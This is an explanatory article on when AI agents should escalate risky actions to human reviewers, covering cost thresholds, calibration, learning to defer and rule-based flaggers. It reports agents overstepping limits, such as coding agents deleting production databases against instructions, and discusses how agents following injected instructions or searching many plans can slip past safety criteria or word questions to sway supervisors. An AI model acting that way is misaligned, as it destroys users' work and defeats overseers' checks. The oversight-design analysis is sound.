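# When an AI System Refers Risky Decisions to People: Calibrating the Flags and Finding Their Source

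## What it means for an AI system to refer risky decisions to people

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions, one after another, using tools such as a command line, an email account or a company's expense system. People who deploy agents usually want them to work alone most of the time but stop before doing something dangerous. One way to achieve this is escalation, in which the agent carries out most actions itself and refers the risky ones to a person, called the reviewer, who approves or refuses them.

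*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes two other common arrangements, in which systems either pause for approval before every potentially consequential action or act first and show a person the results afterwards. Escalation falls between the two, because the agent runs freely until some signal of risk appears. Policy has also moved toward escalation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them, so it recommends human decisions at defined points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It also cites guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which lists four occasions for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible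 actions, outlier behaviour, and boundaries that the user has set.

### From a request to a deleted branch

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository. A branch is a parallel version of that code, on which someone can work without disturbing the rest. Local branches are stored on one programmer's machine, and remote branches on a server that the whole team shares. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked its coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the local ones.

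Under an escalation scheme, the episode would run differently. The agent composes the delete command but does not run it yet, so the command is only a proposed action. A flagger, meaning whatever produces the warning, judges how risky the command is. Suppose, for illustration, that it estimates a 20% chance that the deletion destroys work somebody still needs. It reaches that figure using a risk heuristic, which might score deletions on a shared server as high risk and raise the score further when the request is vague. The threshold is the risk level above which the agent may not proceed alone. If the threshold is 5%, the flagger raises a risk flag. The agent pauses, and the reviewer sees the command, ideally with a list of the branches it would remove. If the reviewer approves, the agent runs it. If the reviewer refuses or has not answered yet, the agent falls back on a baseline action,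 the safe default, which here means leaving every branch where it is.

Any of these stages can fail while the others work. The estimate may be far too low, the threshold may be too high, or the reviewer may approve without reading. Even the baseline action can do damage, because a half-finished database migration, unlike old branches, perhaps cannot wait a week for an answer.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that every action an agent takes contains an implicit decision about escalation, since an agent that runs a command has chosen not to ask. This applies even to an agent with no scheme for referring decisions to people.

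### Why not always ask, or never?

The simplest policy is to ask a person about every decision. Spielberg and Azaria (2021), in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, imagine a household robot that asks for permission every 30 seconds while making dinner, so that its owner might as well cook. They grant that checking every step guarantees safety, but that seems too generous, because it assumes the reviewer reads the two-hundredth question as carefully as the first. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the high rate is partly correct behaviour, but someone who has clicked "approve" all morning is a poor safeguard in the afternoon, because constant asking uses up their attention.

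It is easier to argue against an agent that never asks. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The OECD incident entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. According to the company's chief executive, the agent had met a credential mismatch during a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing (Chandler, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, 2026). It tried to fix the problem itself, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Nine seconds is too short for a person watching the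 screen to step in, and a later review could not have restored the backups, so only stopping the agent before it ran the command would have helped.

Similar incidents happened before the one involving PocketOS. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database against instructions, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

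The threshold for referring a decision to a person has to lie between the extremes, and its place depends on the harm of an error compared with the burden of a question. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju note that an agent that fails to escalate when it is wrong spreads errors at scale, while one that always escalates saves no human work.

### Three places for the flagger

The AI system taking the actions can also be the one that flags them. Anthropic, in an April 2026 account of how it builds trustworthy agents, describes training scenarios that put its model Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforce pausing rather than making assumptions. On complex tasks, Claude checks in with the user about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's usage data, wrote that Claude Code stops to ask more often than people stop it during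 complex tasks. An agent that flags its own actions has the great advantage of context, including the files it has read, the plan it is following and the conversation so far.

The weakness of referring risky decisions to people is that whatever leads an agent to a bad action may also keep it from flagging that action. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it may take more initiative than the user would approve, make an honest mistake about how far the damage could reach, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or file, or pursue a goal of its own. An agent that mistakes a shared branch for its own won't see any need to ask before deleting it, and one following an attacker's instructions has a reason to avoid asking.

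Using a separate model avoids some of this. The separate model reads the proposed action and returns a verdict, which the agent needs before it can proceed. In Claude Code, this second model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. This also means that if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the second model cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

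The flagger can also be a list of fixed rules. In an example from Anthropic, an expense agent might have to flag anything over a hundred dollars. Anyone can read and test such a rule in advance, and it gives the same answer every time. But it covers only what its author thought of. A rule against deleting remote branches would catch the command in the earlier example, but it would also flag the removal of a branch the whole team had agreed to drop, and it would miss a script that deleted branches under another name. Such a rule also gives a yes or no rather than a probability, so one can count its errors but has no probabilities to compare with outcomes. Systems in use tend to combine all three kinds of flagger.

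### Unsure what is wanted, or able to do harm

The branch command deserved a flag both because the request was vague and because the deletion was irreversible. Either problem often occurs without the other. An agent told to file a report may find two folders with nearly the same name and not know which one the user means, but a wrong guess takes seconds to undo. When a user plainly orders an agent to erase a production database, the request is clear, but a question may still be worth the delay.

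The two grounds require different knowledge. As Anthropic notes, an agent can fill many gaps in its instructions through research, but others depend on preferences or intentions that only the user can clarify. Expertise in version control would not reveal which branches this user meant. Whether the deletion would do harm depends on facts the user may not know either, such as whether a colleague is still working on one of the branches.

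*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook treatment, contains an escalation rule that keeps the grounds apart:

escalate ⇔ (p_success < τ_conf) or (action ∈ A_irreversible) or (cost > B_auto)

Here p_success is the estimated probability that the action succeeds, τ_conf is the lowest confidence at which the agent may act alone, A_irreversible is the set of actions that nobody can undo, and B_auto is the amount the agent may spend without asking. Because the conditions are joined by "or", an agent that is 99% sure of success must still ask before an irreversible step, whereas a single averaged score would let high confidence cancel out the irreversibility. The first term doesn't distinguish between an unclear request and a hard task. Either can lower the chance of success, but the user can resolve only the first with a brief clarification.

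A model that flags risky actions can judge the danger correctly but misjudge whether the user consented. When Anthropic examined dangerous commands that its separate model had let through, it found that the model had correctly identified the danger in most of them. But the model had wrongly treated something the user said, such as "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of changes awaiting merging), as permission for a far more drastic step than those words covered.

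### How to tell a good flagger from a bad one

Four easily confused quantities describe how a flagger performs. The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are dangerous. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the flagger lets pass. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging generally reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. The fourth quantity, the share of flags that are justified, depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, and a flagger has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 9 of the 10 dangerous actions but also flags about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags sent to the reviewer are justified.

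When the flagger gives probabilities, its calibration and discrimination also matter. It is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, 5% of the actions it rates 5% likely to do harm should turn out to do harm. Discrimination is how well it ranks harmful actions above harmless ones, regardless of the exact probabilities it gives them. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful action gets a higher score than a randomly drawn harmless one.

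The ten actions below are invented. Two of them do harm, and this 20% base rate is far higher than one would hope to see in practice.

| Proposed action | Stated chance of harm | Does harm? | Flag at 5% threshold | Flag at 2.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all remote branches that match a pattern | 4% | yes | no | yes |
| Overwrite the team's main branch | 3% | yes | no | yes |
| Delete a remote branch its owner has abandoned | 2% | no | no | no |
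| Restart a test server | 2% | no | no | no |
| Delete one local branch | 1% | no | no | no |
| Install a package from the project's list | 1% | no | no | no |
| Edit a file in the project | 1% | no | no | no |
| Run the tests | 1% | no | no | no |
| List the remote branches | 1% | no | no | no |
| Read a file | 1% | no | no | no |

The ranking is perfect, with an AUC of 1, because the harmful action has the higher score in all 16 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless action. But the calibration is very poor. The stated chances add up to 0.17 expected harmful actions, and two occurred. If the ratings were right, two or more would occur in only about 1% of such lists. Someone who trusts the numbers and sets the threshold at 5% gets no flags, a miss rate of 100%. A threshold of 2.5% would produce no errors, but nobody could know to choose it without first seeing which actions did harm.

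A flagger can also be calibrated but useless. If it rated each of these ten actions at 20%, it would match the observed frequency exactly, but any threshold would flag all ten or none.

When an agent ranks its predictions well, whether calibration also matters depends on how the scheme uses the scores. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a coding agent that reviews other people's changes, with a team that automatically blocks a change whenever the agent is more than 85% confident of a bug. The agent's 90%-confident verdicts turn out to be right only 55% of the time, and dozens of legitimate changes stall. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with poorly calibrated scores but a good ranking can still support triage, where the most confident half of its predictions go through and the rest go to people. This works when the only question is how to spend a fixed amount of reviewer time. But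 a promise such as "the agent never acts alone when the risk of harm exceeds 5%" needs calibrated scores, because it is meaningful only if the 5% is a real frequency.

Calibration is easier to fix than ranking. With records of the outcomes, one can map the 3% and 4% ratings in the table to nearly 100% and the rest to nearly zero. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) proves that rescaling scores without changing their order leaves the AUC unchanged, because the AUC depends only on that order. Such a correction therefore cannot help a flagger that ranks badly. People also check calibration less often. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review of prediction models in which 63% reported discrimination and only 36% reported calibration.

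Calibration and discrimination have not improved together in AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, to rate their confidence after finishing each task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on a set of simulated customer-service tasks but not on a set of general research tasks, where it got worse in some of the newest models. This result bears only indirectly on escalation, because the models rated their success after finishing the work, whereas a system that flags risky decisions needs to rate harm before acting.

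### Harriet's cat

Spielberg and Azaria propose scoring actions by their potential harm, and they illustrate this with a dialogue between a household robot, Robbie, and its operator, Harriet. Harriet asks why Robbie did not check with her before acting on "Put the cat into the fridge!" Robbie answers that the action scored 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7, and offers to lower the threshold or improve the model behind the score. Harriet chooses to improve the model and has "cat" added to a list of valuable objects, which raises the action's score to 1.0.

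Robbie's two offers correspond to the two questions any escalation scheme depends on. One is whether anybody can calibrate the flags. In the dialogue, a score of 0.5 is a degree of potential harm, not a probability, so Harriet cannot tell how much danger a threshold of 0.7 lets through or how many needless questions a threshold of 0.4 would bring.

The other question is where the risk heuristic comes from if nobody trained it in. Robbie's score took proper account of cats only because Harriet corrected it after a mistake. Written rules, human labels and training scenarios can supply such knowledge beforehand, but only if somebody has thought of the case or one like it. Spielberg and Azaria consider the objection that judging potential harm takes about as much intelligence as sharing human values, so the scheme merely moves the hard problem into the flagger. They reply that a flagger can be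 crude as long as it errs towards caution. It can flag detergent in the laundry as well as detergent in the salad, because the unnecessary flag only means asking a person an extra question.

That reply covers false alarms but is weaker on misses. In another of their examples, the command "Put the baby on the balcony!" contains no dangerous word, but following it on a freezing day could be terrible. Their remedy is to let the operator list the people and objects that should always prompt a question, which again relies on somebody's foresight. An agent working in an unfamiliar code repository will propose many actions that nobody listed. To stop at the right ones, it needs a warning that comes from something it already has, such as its own uncertainty, the fact that a step cannot be undone, or its general knowledge of the world.

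## When asking a person is worth the cost

An agent that is about to delete some remote branches can either go ahead or ask. Asking always costs something, because it takes the reviewer's time and delays the work. Call this cost c. Going ahead costs nothing if the deletion is harmless and a loss L if it does harm. With a probability of harm p, going ahead costs pL on average, so the agent should ask when

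pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

If a question takes two minutes and rebuilding a lost branch takes 200, the threshold for asking is 2/200, or 1%. For 1,000 deletions that each carry a 3% risk, going ahead every time leads to about 6,000 minutes of rebuilding, while asking every time takes 2,000 minutes. If each deletion carries a risk of only 0.1%, going ahead leads to about 200 minutes of rebuilding, and asking still takes 2,000. A team that sets its threshold at 5% implies that a harmful action is only 20 times as bad as having to ask a question.

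This derivation assumes that the agent knows p, that every harm is equally bad, and that the reviewer never makes a mistake. All three assumptions usually fail, and each failure changes the threshold.

### From cheque readers to language models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju state the same rule in terms of being right. In their model, an AI system predicts what a person would choose in a yes-or-no decision, estimates the probability that its prediction is correct, and then either acts on it or escalates. Escalating costs c_ℓ, the person's labour. Acting on a wrong prediction costs c_w, and acting on a correct one costs nothing. Their Theorem 1 shows that, for a calibrated system, a single threshold minimises the expected cost:

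τ* = 1 − c_ℓ/c_w

The system should escalate whenever its probability of being right is below τ*. Since the probability of being wrong is one minus the probability of being right, this is c/L measured from the other end. Costs of 2 and 200 give a threshold of 99%, and an error that costs four times as much as a question gives 75%. (The language models that they tested often departed widely from the rule.)

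The engineer C. K. Chow had derived the rule in 1957, for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Chow's machine could decline to identify a character when the signal was ambiguous. A second paper, from 1970, has the machine pass such characters on for a rescan or manual inspection whenever the probability of its best guess falls below 1 − t, where

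t = (W_r − W_c)/(W_e − W_c)

and W_r, W_c and W_e are the costs of a rejection, a correct reading and an error. If a correct reading costs nothing, t is W_r/W_e, which is c/L again. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), a collection edited by Ashok Agrawala, reprints both papers.

The 1970 paper also shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejections alone, which would be very useful for oversight if its assumptions held. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 1.1% to 1.0% sends another 500 actions to the reviewer. Each has a risk of about 1%, so about five would have done harm. Adding up such slices, from a threshold of zero to the one in use, gives the number of harmful actions that still go ahead without review. A team could therefore estimate its misses before anything had gone wrong. But the sum relies entirely on the flagger's own risk estimates. For the ten invented actions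 in the previous section's table, it would give 0.17 harmful actions, when two occurred.

Stating c and L in the same unit can be hard, for instance when one is minutes of work and the other is injury to a patient. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, examine two ways around this. A team can fix the share of decisions that the machine must handle alone and minimise the losses on them, or it can fix the average loss it will tolerate and let the machine handle as many decisions as possible within that limit. They prove that both lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's, which ranks decisions by expected loss and refers everything above a cut-off. A team with time for 50 reviews a day can therefore flag the 50 actions with the highest expected loss without deciding how much a reviewer's minute is worth, though it still has to put the different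 harms on a common scale.

### What a wrong estimate costs

The second theorem of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju concerns a system that reports p + μ when its real probability of being right is p, where μ is the same for every estimate. The system then behaves as if its threshold were τ* − μ. With a threshold of 99% and an overconfidence of three percentage points, it acts alone whenever its real chance of being right is at least 96%. This includes actions with a 4% risk of error, which lose eight minutes on average, when a question would take two.

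The expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction (Theorem 2). The proof uses a small increase in the threshold, which makes the system escalate a few more decisions. Each adds c_ℓ in labour and saves (1 − τ)c_w in expected errors, and these amounts are equal only at τ*.

A system that is underconfident by three points never reports more than 97% confidence, so at this threshold it asks about everything, including whether it may read a file. At a threshold of 75%, the same bias would only move the effective threshold to 78%. A smaller bias can ruin a scheme when the harm it is meant to catch is rarer.

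However, failing to ask can waste far more time than asking needlessly. A needless question wastes at most c, here two minutes, while a missing question can waste up to L − c, or 198 minutes, if the action was certain to do harm.

Real errors are rarely constant. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives a bound that holds for any pattern of errors, in a setting where a small language model hands hard tasks to a larger one. If the threshold is set where the two options have the same expected loss, the extra expected loss per decision is at most L times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. When L is 200 minutes and the average gap is one percentage point, the bound is two minutes per decision, which is as much time as asking a person about every action would take.

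That is a worst case, because most errors in the estimated probability don't change the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. If the machine may act alone above 80%, it doesn't matter whether its real chance of being right is 88% or 96%. The damage comes from cases that belong below the threshold but appear to be above it. In a simulation, Shaikh gave up to 30% of the failing cases the same signals as successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model's rate of asking for help also fell, from 47% to 37%, so a team that tracked only the number of questions would have thought the system was improving.

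An agent may also misjudge some kinds of action more than others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold doesn't give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. A coding agent that underrates the danger of deletions but judges installations well would therefore ask a person about deletions at a lower estimated risk, and keep its threshold for installations unchanged.

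### How likely, and how bad

The 1% threshold applies to a loss of 200 minutes, but an agent's mistakes can range from losing a scratch file to losing a company. Chow noted in 1957 that misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine. For each of the hypothetical actions below, asking takes two minutes.

| Proposed action | Chance of harm | Loss if it does harm (minutes) | Expected loss (minutes) | Ask? |
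|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a scratch file | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | no |
| Restart a shared test server | 2% | 30 | 0.6 | no |
| Delete old remote branches | 4% | 200 | 8 | yes |
| Reconfigure the only backup system | 0.0001% | 10,000,000 | 10 | yes |

The one-in-a-million harm deserves a flag even though the 5% harm does not. Ten million minutes is about 80 years of one person's working time, which is a plausible estimate of the harm to a firm from losing every customer record it has. Ranking these actions by probability alone would put the backup system last, although its expected loss is the highest of the four. If an action can go wrong in several ways, the expected loss is the sum of each outcome's probability times its loss.

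An error in L is therefore as harmful as a proportional error in p. An agent that mistakes a production database for a test copy may correctly judge that its command will erase the data but still underestimate the loss by a factor of a thousand.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, applied unequal losses to a real prediction task. A classifier predicted on which days the Columbia River would be warmer than 18°C, which can harm migrating salmon. They assigned a loss of 1 to each expert review, 100 to a missed warm day and 3 to a false alarm. With these losses and a perfect reviewer, a day the classifier calls safe needs review if the chance of error exceeds 1%, and a day it calls warm needs review if that chance exceeds 33%.

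They then compared a simple rule based on the classifier's own confidence with a purpose-built risk model that combined six groups of warning signals. The risk model ranked the classifier's errors slightly better, with an AUC of 0.889 against 0.869, but it cost 0.567 per day against the simple rule's 0.416. It sent 44% of days to the expert, compared with 31% for the simple rule. The likely reason is that the risk model had to estimate risks as small as the 1% threshold after training on 1,195 examples, only about 98 of them errors. So a flagger can rank errors better and still cost more if its risk estimates are unreliable near the threshold.

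### When the reviewer misses things

Suppose the reviewer stops only a share h of the harmful actions that arrive and approves the rest. Asking now costs c plus the harm that slips through, (1 − h)pL. This is less than pL, the cost of going ahead, when

p > c/(hL).

If the reviewer catches half the harmful actions, the threshold for asking rises from 1% to 2%, and if the reviewer catches a tenth, it rises to 10%. If h, the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, is only 1%, the threshold reaches 100% and no question is worth asking. The value of h has to come from experiments with human reviewers rather than from theory.

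The formula compares asking only with going ahead, so an agent with a poor reviewer should still check whether the action is worth taking at all. When h is 0.1, an action with a 9% risk falls below the threshold for asking, but the expected loss is still 18 minutes. If the action is worth less than that to the user, the agent should take the baseline action and leave the branches where they are.

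*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes the reviewer's errors differently. It considers software that reads the fields of financial documents and a person who may check them. A checked field still has a probability r_H of being wrong, however likely it was to be wrong beforehand. Review is then worthwhile only if the software's probability of being wrong exceeds r_H + c/L. If c/L is 1%, an r_H of 1% raises the threshold from 1% to 2%. Shaikh derives the same formula for review by a larger model that is not always right. Yu and colleagues add that reviewing a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine on those cases. On the river data, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time.

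This version suits a reviewer who does the work again and can introduce new mistakes. The version with h fits an agent's reviewer better, because approving a harmless command doesn't make it harmful. Such a reviewer can still refuse a harmless command. If that happens 5% of the time and wastes 20 minutes each time, each question takes about three minutes on average instead of two, and the threshold rises to about 1.5%.

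The share of dangerous actions that a scheme stops depends on both the flagger and the reviewer. It equals (1 − miss rate) × h, where h is the share of flagged dangerous actions that the reviewer stops. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-assistance programme, varies the two parts separately. In its main scenario, AI flags 80% of the detectable errors and people correct 80% of the real errors flagged, so 64% get fixed. Lowering either figure to 60% reduces the share fixed to 48%. In both cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target if people review only what the AI flags. If people also do ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 reach it with the weaker AI and 24 with the weaker reviewers. Checking some unflagged actions therefore partly makes up for a flagger's misses.

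Some published thresholds account for none of this. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes calibrated probabilities and perfect reviewers, and leaves reviewer error to future work.

The cost c also depends on how many questions the system asks. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, spending longer on one AI draft delays every other task in the reviewer's queue, so review is worthwhile only at a higher level of risk. If a large number of questions raises c from two minutes per question to six, the threshold in the branch example rises from 1% to 3%. The higher threshold leads to fewer questions, which shortens the queue and lowers c again, so the threshold has to be consistent with the number of questions it produces.

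### Learning where the person does better

A single h describes a reviewer only crudely. Someone who knows the team may recognise nine in ten deletions that would destroy a colleague's work, but notice only one in twenty malicious packages hidden in a long list. With the costs used so far, the threshold would be 1.1% for the deletions and 20% for the packages. Learning-to-defer methods train a flagger on such differences.

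*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the idea with the example of a skin cancer model that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would refer those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. For illnesses that the doctor knows well, the model should refer more cases than its own confidence would suggest. Madras and colleagues replace the fixed penalty for a rejection with the loss that the particular decision-maker would incur on each case. They prove that this reduces to Chow's setting when the person's loss is the same on every case.

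Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the ideal rule for the case where every error costs the same and a question costs nothing extra. The machine should defer when its best guess is no more likely to be right than the person:

max_y P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x)

Here x is the information the machine has, Y is the correct answer and M is the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag argue that training a model of each side separately and then comparing them wastes capacity, because the machine's model is partly fitted to cases that the person will handle anyway. In their illustration, a simple classifier cannot fit two groups of data at once, and an expert already gets one group perfectly right. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and may fail on both, while one trained together with the deferral rule can concentrate on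 the group that the expert finds hard. Their method treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give, and rewards that answer during training whenever the expert was right.

They tested this on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated person who made the errors that real annotators had made and was right 95.2% of the time. With joint training, the machine and the person together were right 96.3% of the time. The machine answered for about 52% of the images itself and was right on 99.2% of them. When they instead used separately trained confidence scores to decide who should answer, the machine answered for 79% of the images and the team's accuracy was 95.1%, no better than the person alone. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a later proof that the joint training method can fail to find an error-free division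 of labour even when the available models allow one.

The main obstacle to using learning to defer with agents is a lack of suitable data. The method needs many cases that record both the person's decision and the correct one. Annotators can label thousands of photographs, but few organisations have records of thousands of destructive commands, each with a reviewer's verdict and a known outcome.

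Deferring can also waste the machine's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) proves that a predictor which combines the machine's information with the person's can be more accurate than any scheme that gives each decision wholly to one of them. In the branch example, the agent has the list of branches its pattern matches, and the user knows which ones colleagues still need. The agent would therefore do better to ask "Is anyone still working on these three branches?" than "May I run this command?"

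### Why a good flagger still raises mostly false alarms

In the previous section's example of rare dangers, fewer than 2% of the flags were justified. The general formula uses the base rate b, the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f. Out of all proposed actions, a share b(1 − m) are dangerous and flagged, and a share (1 − b)f are harmless and flagged. The share of flags that are correct is therefore

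b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

Even a better flagger does no better on this measure if dangerous actions are rarer. Suppose 100 of a million actions are dangerous, and the flagger has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 95 of the dangerous actions but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Eliminating the misses would hardly help, because only 100 of the 10,099 flags would then be correct. There are so many harmless actions that 1% of them far outnumber all the dangerous ones. The SNAP simulation assumes that 80% of flags point to real errors. To match that here, the flagger could raise only about 24 false alarms in the million actions.

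A low share of correct flags does not by itself mean that the threshold is wrong. With a threshold of 1%, the cost rule flags an action that has a 98% chance of being harmless, because asking a person takes far less time than the harm would waste. Whether the flags save time overall depends on how much time each dangerous action would waste. Reviewing all 10,094 flags takes about 20,200 minutes. If each dangerous action would waste 200 minutes, a perfect reviewer saves 19,000 minutes, slightly less than the review takes. If each would waste 2,000 minutes, the reviewer saves 190,000.

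These calculations assume h stays fixed, which is optimistic. A person who has approved a hundred harmless commands in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. If h fell to 0.1 as a result, the saving in the more serious case would drop from 190,000 minutes to 19,000, and the same flags would no longer be worth reading.

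## Risk flags from written rules and from human labels

The formulas for when to ask all depend on p, the probability that an action does harm. People can supply p directly by writing down which actions are dangerous, or by labelling examples and training a model to imitate their judgements.

### Lists and limits

A written rule can list forbidden actions, list permitted ones, or set a limit on some quantity such as money. An agent with only a forbidden list carries out unlisted actions without asking, while an agent with only a permitted list asks about them first. Suppose an agent proposes 500 unlisted actions, five of which would do harm. If each question takes two minutes and each harmful action loses 200 minutes, either policy loses 1,000 minutes, assuming the reviewer catches all five harmful actions when asked. The permitted list is therefore better when more than 1% of unlisted actions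 are harmful, which is the threshold c/L applied to a whole category instead of a single action.

Even a permitted action can do harm in unusual circumstances. Running the tests is normally safe, but not if somebody has pointed them at the production database.

Limits have other gaps. An expense agent that has to flag any purchase over $100 can still buy $180 worth of equipment in two orders without asking anyone. A limit on the daily total closes that gap, but someone has to notice it first. A limit can also apply to the wrong quantity. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) gave language models control of a robot arm and instructed them to move a harmful object to where it could hurt a child or a pet. The system prompt mentioned safety checks that clamp movements if they are too fast or out of bounds. Such checks would not stop a slow, accurate movement that leaves a dangerous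 object within a child's reach.

*AGENTSAFE* (2025), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, has a more general rule. An instruction is unsafe if the resulting plan contains at least one action a for which

harm(a, x) > τ_x

Here x is a person, an object or the agent itself, harm(a, x) is the estimated severity of the damage to x, and τ_x is the threshold for x. A designer can set τ_x near zero for a child and much higher for a cardboard box. A weakness of the rule is that it checks actions one at a time, so ten actions that each do slightly less damage than τ_x all pass. People can write down the thresholds, but the rule still needs a separate estimate of harm(a, x), which is the risk heuristic itself.

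### Criteria that a search can get around

Written criteria can be more abstract than a list of commands. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2021 post that a very powerful AI system cannot be safe without a good knowledge of human values, because effects are "large" or "dangerous" only by human standards. Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that the system could manage with much less than complete knowledge. Armstrong's follow-up post, *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, quotes Byrnes's proposed criteria. The system should accept an action only if it "pattern-matches less than 1%" to each of several descriptions, including "I'm causing destruction", "the supervisor wouldn't like this" and "I'm changing my own motivation and control systems". If no action passes, the system does nothing.

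Byrnes also warned that a system might never act if it does nothing whenever it has doubts. It therefore needs a motive to find out whether a suspicious plan is acceptable, probably by asking its supervisor, but it might then word its questions to get the answer that lets it proceed. To take the wording out of its control, Byrnes suggested that the system could press a button that sends the supervisor a record of its internal state. The supervisor would examine the record with interpretability tools, which are methods for reading what a model computes internally. This works only if those tools can show what the plan would do.

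Another commenter objected that if a system searches for plans that satisfy handwritten criteria, it will find plans that satisfy them but violate criteria nobody wrote down. A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the criteria wrongly pass 1% of dangerous plans. If the system thinks of one dangerous plan and submits it, the plan has a 1% chance of passing. But if it generates 100 dangerous plans and the criteria err independently on each, the chance that at least one passes is

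1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If the dangerous plans finish the task fastest because they skip some precaution, the system will choose one that passed. The miss rate is still 1% per plan, but the system acts dangerously in 63% of such tasks.

The commenter concluded that handwritten criteria are useful only if the system does not use them to generate its ideas. This condition is hard to meet when an agent tries again after each refusal, because repeated attempts are also a search for something that passes. After ten dangerous attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is almost 10%.

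Armstrong's own objection is that a plan can consist of typical actions with typical consequences and still work by abnormal means. In his example, an AI system makes a video to persuade somebody of something reasonable, and the colour scheme happens to hypnotise that particular viewer. Any observer's description of the plan would sound acceptable. The defence in the comments is that the criteria should apply to the plan as the system understands it, which would include the hypnotic effect if the system chose the colours for that purpose. This defence seems right, but it gives up the main advantage of a written rule, because it replaces a text that anyone can check with a judgement inside the system.

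In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith argues that rule-like restraints built into an AI system's motivations need not resemble human ones, as long as they lead to safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs the system actually meets. Carlsmith concedes that a system with long-term goals could still find a harmful plan that its restraints happen to allow, a problem called the "nearest unblocked strategy".

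### A score learned from labels

Spielberg and Azaria propose a learned score, called criticality, instead of a list. It runs from 0 for minimal potential harm to 1 for extremely high potential harm. The score should be high for every harmful action, but it may also be high for some harmless ones. For example, "Send the secret military report to B.M.!" should score high even if B.M. turns out to be a colleague, so that the model doesn't have to identify B.M.

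The model splits a command into a verb, a direct object and an indirect object, and computes three scores. The verb score is high when a destructive verb applies to something valuable, so smashing a laptop scores high and smashing a banana scores low. The object score is high when the command mentions something dangerous, such as detergent. The value score is high when the command mentions anyone or anything on the operator's list of special objects. Spielberg and Azaria suggest combining the scores by either taking the highest or adding them with weights. If a command scores 1.0 on one component and zero on the others, taking the highest gives 1.0, which is above the threshold of 0.7 that the robot Robbie used, but averaging with equal weights gives 0.33, which is below it.

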